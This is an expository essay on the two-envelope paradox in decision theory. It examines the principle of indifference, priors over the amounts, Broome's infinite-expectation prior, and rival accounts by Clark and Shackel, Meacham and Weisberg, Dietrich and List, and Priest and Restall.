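Philosophers disagree about whether the principle can support this argument. Weatherson, arguing against a principle of Adam Elga's about people who can't tell whether they are duplicates, accepts that you should treat two possibilities alike when your evidence about them is alike. But he thinks you can do so without giving each a probability of 1/2. You could give both the same range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8, which avoids turning ignorance into a precise guide to action. Novack, in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, defends the principle against a well-known counterexample. A factory is about to make a square with sides of up to 2 inches, and you know nothing else about it. You have no reason to favour a side below 1 inch over a longer one, so the probability of a side below 1 inch seems to be 1/2. But the area could be anything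 up to 4 square inches, and you have no reason to favour any of the ranges 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, so the probability of an area below 1 square inch seems to be 1/4, even though the squares with an area below 1 square inch are the same ones with a side below 1 inch. Novack keeps the principle by denying that beliefs must obey the laws of probability. His version requires only that you don't lean towards either of two possibilities when you have no more reason to believe one than the other, and you can meet it by suspending judgement.

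Neither view gives you the probability of 1/2 that you need to calculate an expected value for the envelopes. Novack's principle forbids you to favour the possibility that you hold the envelope filled first, but doesn't assign that possibility a probability. Weatherson assigns it a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If someone put $100 in the first envelope and your probability of holding it runs from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected result of switching runs from a loss of $15 to a gain of $15.

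## What happens when probabilities are assigned to the amounts?

If you pick A at random, it has an even chance of holding less than B. The switching argument rests on the stronger assumption that, whatever amount A contains, B is equally likely to contain double or half of it. Whether this can be true depends on the prior probabilities of the amounts, which the puzzle doesn't specify.

### The chance that B is double

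Suppose that the smaller amount is 2ᵏ dollars with probability pₖ, so it is $1 with probability p₀, $2 with probability p₁, and so on. A can contain 2ᵏ in two ways. Either 2ᵏ is the smaller amount and you picked it, which has a probability of pₖ/2, or the smaller amount is 2ᵏ⁻¹ and you picked the larger, which has a probability of pₖ₋₁/2. B is double only in the first case, so the chance that B is double, given that A contains 2ᵏ, is

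(pₖ/2) / (pₖ/2 + pₖ₋₁/2) = pₖ / (pₖ + pₖ₋₁).

This is 1/2 only if pₖ and pₖ₋₁ are equal. If the smaller amount is half as likely to be $8 as $4, for example, and you find $8 in A, then B has only a 1/3 chance of containing $16. Clark and Shackel (2000), in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, explain the mistake in terms of pairs. A random pick guarantees that "x in A, 2x in B" is as likely as "2x in A, x in B", but not that it is as likely as "x in A, x/2 in B".

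No probability distribution makes B equally likely to be double or half at every amount. All the pₖ would have to be equal. There also couldn't be a smallest amount, since B would be certain to be double if A contained it, so the list would have to run down through 50 cents and 25 cents without end. But infinitely many equal positive numbers add up to infinity, not 1, which makes this an improper prior. It would give a finite weight to all the amounts between a cent and a trillion dollars, and an infinite weight to the amounts outside that range.

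### Priors with a finite average

Now suppose that the smaller amount is $1, $2 or $4, each with probability 1/3. This gives the six equally likely cases in de Canson's example, sorted here by what A contains.

| Amount in A | Probability | Average in B | Average gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/6 | $2 | $1 |
| $2 | 1/3 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| $4 | 1/3 | $5 | $1 |
| $8 | 1/6 | $4 | −$4 |

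Switching gains you money on average at three of the four amounts, and at $2 and $4 the average gain is exactly 25%, as in the switching argument. But the overall average gain is 1/6 · 1 + 1/3 · 0.50 + 1/3 · 1 − 1/6 · 4 = 0, because the loss at $8 is rare but large enough to cancel the gains at the other amounts. In the opened version, you can avoid that loss by switching unless you see $8, which raises your average from $3.50 to about $4.17.

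Any prior with a maximum amount works the same way, but a maximum isn't essential. In an example from Clark and Shackel, the smaller amount is $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/3, $4 with probability 1/9, and so on, with the probability divided by three each time. The amounts have no limit, but each envelope is worth $3.75 on average. On average, switching gains you money if A contains $1 or $2 and loses you money at every larger amount, and the gains and losses again cancel.

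### Broome's prior

In 1995, the philosopher John Broome published a prior that makes switching look good at every amount. It sets pₖ = 2ᵏ/3ᵏ⁺¹, so the probabilities are 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, which add up to 1. You could produce it by starting with $1 and tossing a coin that lands tails two times in three, doubling the money for each tail until the coin lands heads. You would then put the result in one envelope and twice as much in the other, and shuffle the envelopes.

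Each probability is 2/3 of the one before. If A contains more than $1, the chance that B is double is (2/3)/(2/3 + 1) = 2/5, and the chance that B is half is 3/5. So B is worth 2/5 · 2 + 3/5 · 1/2 = 11/10 of A on average. If A contains $1, B contains $2. So whatever you find in A, you should expect more from B. This time the calculation uses the right probability for each amount.

However, the expected value of each envelope is infinite. The expected value of the smaller amount is the sum of 2ᵏ · pₖ over all k, which is 1/3 + 4/9 + 16/27 + … Each term is 4/3 of the one before, so the sum grows without limit. A and B each contain at least the smaller amount, so their expected values are infinite too.

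Ackermans proves that every prior that favours switching at every amount has an infinite expected value. When A contains 2ᵏ, you either gain 2ᵏ, with a weight of pₖ, or lose 2ᵏ⁻¹, with a weight of pₖ₋₁. Switching is favourable only if 2ᵏ · pₖ is greater than 2ᵏ⁻¹ · pₖ₋₁. These products are also the terms you add to find the expected value of the smaller amount. If switching is favourable at every possible amount, these positive terms keep growing, so their sum is infinite. If the expected value is finite, there must therefore be at least one amount at which switching isn't favourable.

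### Chalmers's version

In *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, Chalmers (2002) shows that the paradox doesn't depend on one envelope containing twice as much as the other. In his version, someone fills each envelope separately by tossing a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the envelope gets 2ⁿ dollars. The expected value of each envelope is 1/2 · 2 + 1/4 · 4 + 1/8 · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Any amount you find in A is finite, so you would always want to swap it for B, even though nothing favours B before you look.

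Chalmers rejects the inference from "whatever A contains, you should prefer B once you know it" to "you should prefer B now". It resembles dominance reasoning, in which you choose an option because it is better however things turn out, but Dietrich and List explain how it differs. If B contained more than A in every possible case, you should take B. When you see $2 in A under Broome's prior, however, B could contain either more or less. B is better only on average, and when expected values are infinite, being better on average for each amount in A doesn't make B better overall.

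You might still feel uneasy about keeping A if you know you will regret your choice when you open the envelope. Ackermans discusses a principle from the philosopher Alan Hájek, which forbids choosing an option if you are certain that a rational future self will wish you had chosen the other. Ackermans thinks this implies that you should switch, and takes this as a reason to doubt the principle. But Hájek makes an exception if both options have this drawback. Both do if you will open only the envelope you take, because after switching and looking inside B, you would wish you had kept A. The principle then gives you no reason to switch.

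One way to avoid all this is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose money beyond $1,024 adds nothing to your utility. Under Broome's prior, you should still switch if A contains $512 or less. If it contains $1,024, switching can only hurt you, and if it contains more, switching makes no difference. The expected loss at $1,024 exactly cancels the expected gains below it, as the loss at $8 did in the finite example.

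In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) objects that bounding utility changes how you should choose even when nothing infinite is involved. With the limit at $1,024, if you had $1,024, you wouldn't give up a cent of it for a 99 per cent chance of a million. A gentler limit would avoid this extreme result, but large enough sums would still hardly matter. A limit also changes the puzzle, which assumes that you want as much money as possible on average. A better reason not to worry about Broome's prior in practice is that nobody has an unlimited supply of money, though that doesn't tell you what to do if someone did.

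### Indifference or no ranking?

When both expected values are infinite, subtracting one from the other gives no answer. Adding up the possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability, doesn't settle the matter either. Under Broome's prior they are

1/6 − 1/6 + 2/9 − 2/9 + 8/27 − 8/27 + …

The first 1/6 is for $1 in A and $2 in B, and the −1/6 is for the reverse. If you pair each gain with the loss that mirrors it, the total is zero. If you group the terms by the amount in A, you get 1/6 + (2/9 − 1/6) + (8/27 − 2/9) + …, in which every group is positive. Grouping them by the amount in B makes every group negative.

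Clark and Shackel argue that only the first grouping is correct, because every case in which you gain by switching has an equally likely case with the envelopes reversed, and the other groupings always leave the latest gain or loss unpaired. They also give a prior for which the three groupings produce finite totals of 7/12 of a dollar, zero and −7/12 of a dollar. So rejecting infinite totals isn't enough to dismiss the conflict.

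Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, reply that standard decision theory doesn't rank the two options. On their account, an expected value exists only if its terms add up to the same total in any order. They think the appeal to symmetry would persuade only people who already agree with it. Everyone accepts that the whole list of gains and losses is symmetrical, but it doesn't follow that every partial total must be. And if the envelopes' symmetry is a reason to treat them alike, you can appeal to it directly, without choosing a special way to do the sum.

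In their response, Clark and Shackel, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, say that the grouping should reflect how the envelopes were filled. They compare the usual game with one in which someone fills A first and then puts half or double in B, with chances that depend on the amount in A. They say you should switch in this second game, for an average gain of 7/12 of a dollar, but be indifferent in the usual one. However, the two games give every pair of amounts exactly the same probability. In both, for instance, the chance of $1 in A and $2 in B is 1/12, and so is the chance of $2 in A and $1 in B. If you care only about money, you have no reason to treat the games differently. (Priest and Restall's Mechanism 2 is another matter, because its fair coin does change the probabilities of the pairs.)

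The two sides also disagree about the opened version. Meacham and Weisberg say you should switch whatever you find, since only two outcomes remain and the expected gain is positive. Clark and Shackel say you should ignore what you find unless it is $1, because always switching is no better than always keeping. Meacham and Weisberg have the better argument, since even Clark and Shackel accept that if you picked out all the rounds with $2 in A, switching would probably gain you money on average. You can agree that you should switch after looking and still see no reason to switch before looking, if you reject the inference that Chalmers criticises.

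Dietrich and List argue for indifference by assuming that your preference between two gambles depends only on how likely each payoff is, so they don't need to add up gains and losses. Under Broome's prior, A and B each have a 1/6 chance of containing $1, a 5/18 chance of containing $2, and so on for every amount. Since A and B offer the same chances, and any gamble is as good as itself, B must be as good as A. Their assumption is a rule about preferences, not the principle of indifference, and it applies however you feel about risk.

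Your preference can change predictably when you open an envelope, even if you ignore averages and no payoff exceeds $1. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, the two amounts can be any fractions between $0 and $1, and the probabilities of the amounts are the same for each envelope. Someone who judges options by their worst possible result should be indifferent before opening A, but will always keep A after opening it, because B could contain less.

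Whether you are indifferent between the envelopes or have no ranking of them matters if someone adds $1 to B. If you were indifferent, A and B were equally good before, so B is now better and you should switch. If you had no ranking, you may still have none, just as someone torn between two careers may stay torn after one employer adds a dollar to the salary.

Under Broome's prior, standard theory still doesn't rank the envelopes after the dollar is added to B, because the expected gain from switching is $1 plus an undefined sum. But there is a strong case for switching. B is certain to contain at least $2, while A has only a 5/6 chance of containing that much. For any sum, B is at least as likely as A to contain that much, and for some sums it is more likely. The fact that both envelopes have infinite expected values isn't enough to make them equally good. As Dietrich and List point out,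 you would then have to be indifferent between a gamble with an infinite expected value and the same gamble with a dollar added.

### Later theories of infinite gambles

More recent work extends decision theory to gambles like these. In 2008, for example, the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two options case by case and averaging the differences. This works if one gamble always pays a dollar more than another, since the average difference is then a dollar. It doesn't help with Broome's envelopes, because the differences are the same gains and losses whose total depends on the order in which you add them.

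Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* builds on Colyvan's proposal in a way that preserves two principles. The first is that if two options give the same probabilities of the same payoffs, either both are permissible or neither is. The second is that you may not choose an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. By the first principle, neither envelope can be the only right choice. By the second, you should take B once it has the extra dollar. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) bases a general decision theory on the second principle and uses it to choose between options whose expected values are undefined.

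Ord instead replaces the single infinity of standard theory with infinite numbers of different sizes, from a system called the hyperreals. He calculates a gamble's value from the probabilities of its payoffs, so A and B get the same infinite value, which also supports indifference.

The first of Meacham's principles is open to dispute. He reports a 2009 proof by Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues that it leads to a contradiction when combined with other plausible assumptions, but he argues that the proof doesn't refute it. Even so, the dollar test counts in favour of indifference, at least for someone who cares only about the payoffs.

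### Priest and Restall on priors

In passages that Hoffmann quotes, Priest and Restall imagine that you open envelope A and find $10. B must contain $5 or $20, but you can't work out how likely each is without knowing how likely each pair of amounts was beforehand. B contains $5 if the envelopes were certain to hold $5 and $10, and $20 if they were certain to hold $10 and $20. Both priors fit what you know, so Priest and Restall call it fallacious to give $5 and $20 a probability of 1/2 each, but they don't try to find the right prior.

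The argument is right about the version in which you open your envelope. If you find $10, switching gains you $10 or loses you $5, so it pays on average if the chance that the other envelope holds $20 is more than 1/3. That chance is above 1/3 on some priors and below it on others, and the puzzle gives you no way to choose between them.

Priest and Restall also apply this point to the closed version. They say that there are "infinitely many equally good distributions consistent with our knowledge", and that you can answer any argument based on one of them by pointing to others that support the opposite choice. This is wrong if you picked at random and the expected value is finite, because a random pick gives the envelopes equal expected value for every pair of amounts, and therefore under every such prior. Priest and Restall's own two priors favor different choices once you see $10 in A,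 but before that, you should be indifferent under both.

In the closed version, different priors can favor opposite choices if you didn't pick at random. Someone might have steered you to the envelope with $10 rather than the one with $20, or the other way round. Priest and Restall's claim is true of this case, but a conflict between priors is a poor argument for indifference. Suppose you find $10 in A and someone adds $1 to B. If you had been indifferent, you should now switch. But B contains $6 under one of their priors and $21 under the other, so the two still favor opposite choices. If that conflict was your only reason for not preferring either envelope, you weren't indifferent, because you had no ranking of the two.

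Broome's case is harder for Priest and Restall's diagnosis, because you know exactly how the envelopes were filled. Someone used a biased coin to choose the smaller amount and then shuffled the envelopes, which is Mechanism 1. The matching calculation, Form 1, gives the right answer, but the argument for switching doesn't use Form 2. It treats each amount in A separately and uses the correct chances of 2/5 and 3/5, so they can't object that it uses the wrong form or leaves out the mechanism.

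Form 1 also needs more support here than when the expected value is finite. It shows that you should be indifferent if you know the smaller amount, n. To reach the same conclusion when you don't know n, you have to infer that what is rational for every possible value of n is rational overall. The argument for switching makes the same kind of inference using the amount in A. When the expected value is finite, both inferences are safe and their conclusions can't conflict. Under Broome's prior they do conflict, and knowing the mechanism isn't enough to decide which inference to trust. Dietrich and List's assumption justifies indifference, because A and B offer the same chances of every payoff, but Priest and Restall's diagnosis doesn't include that assumption.
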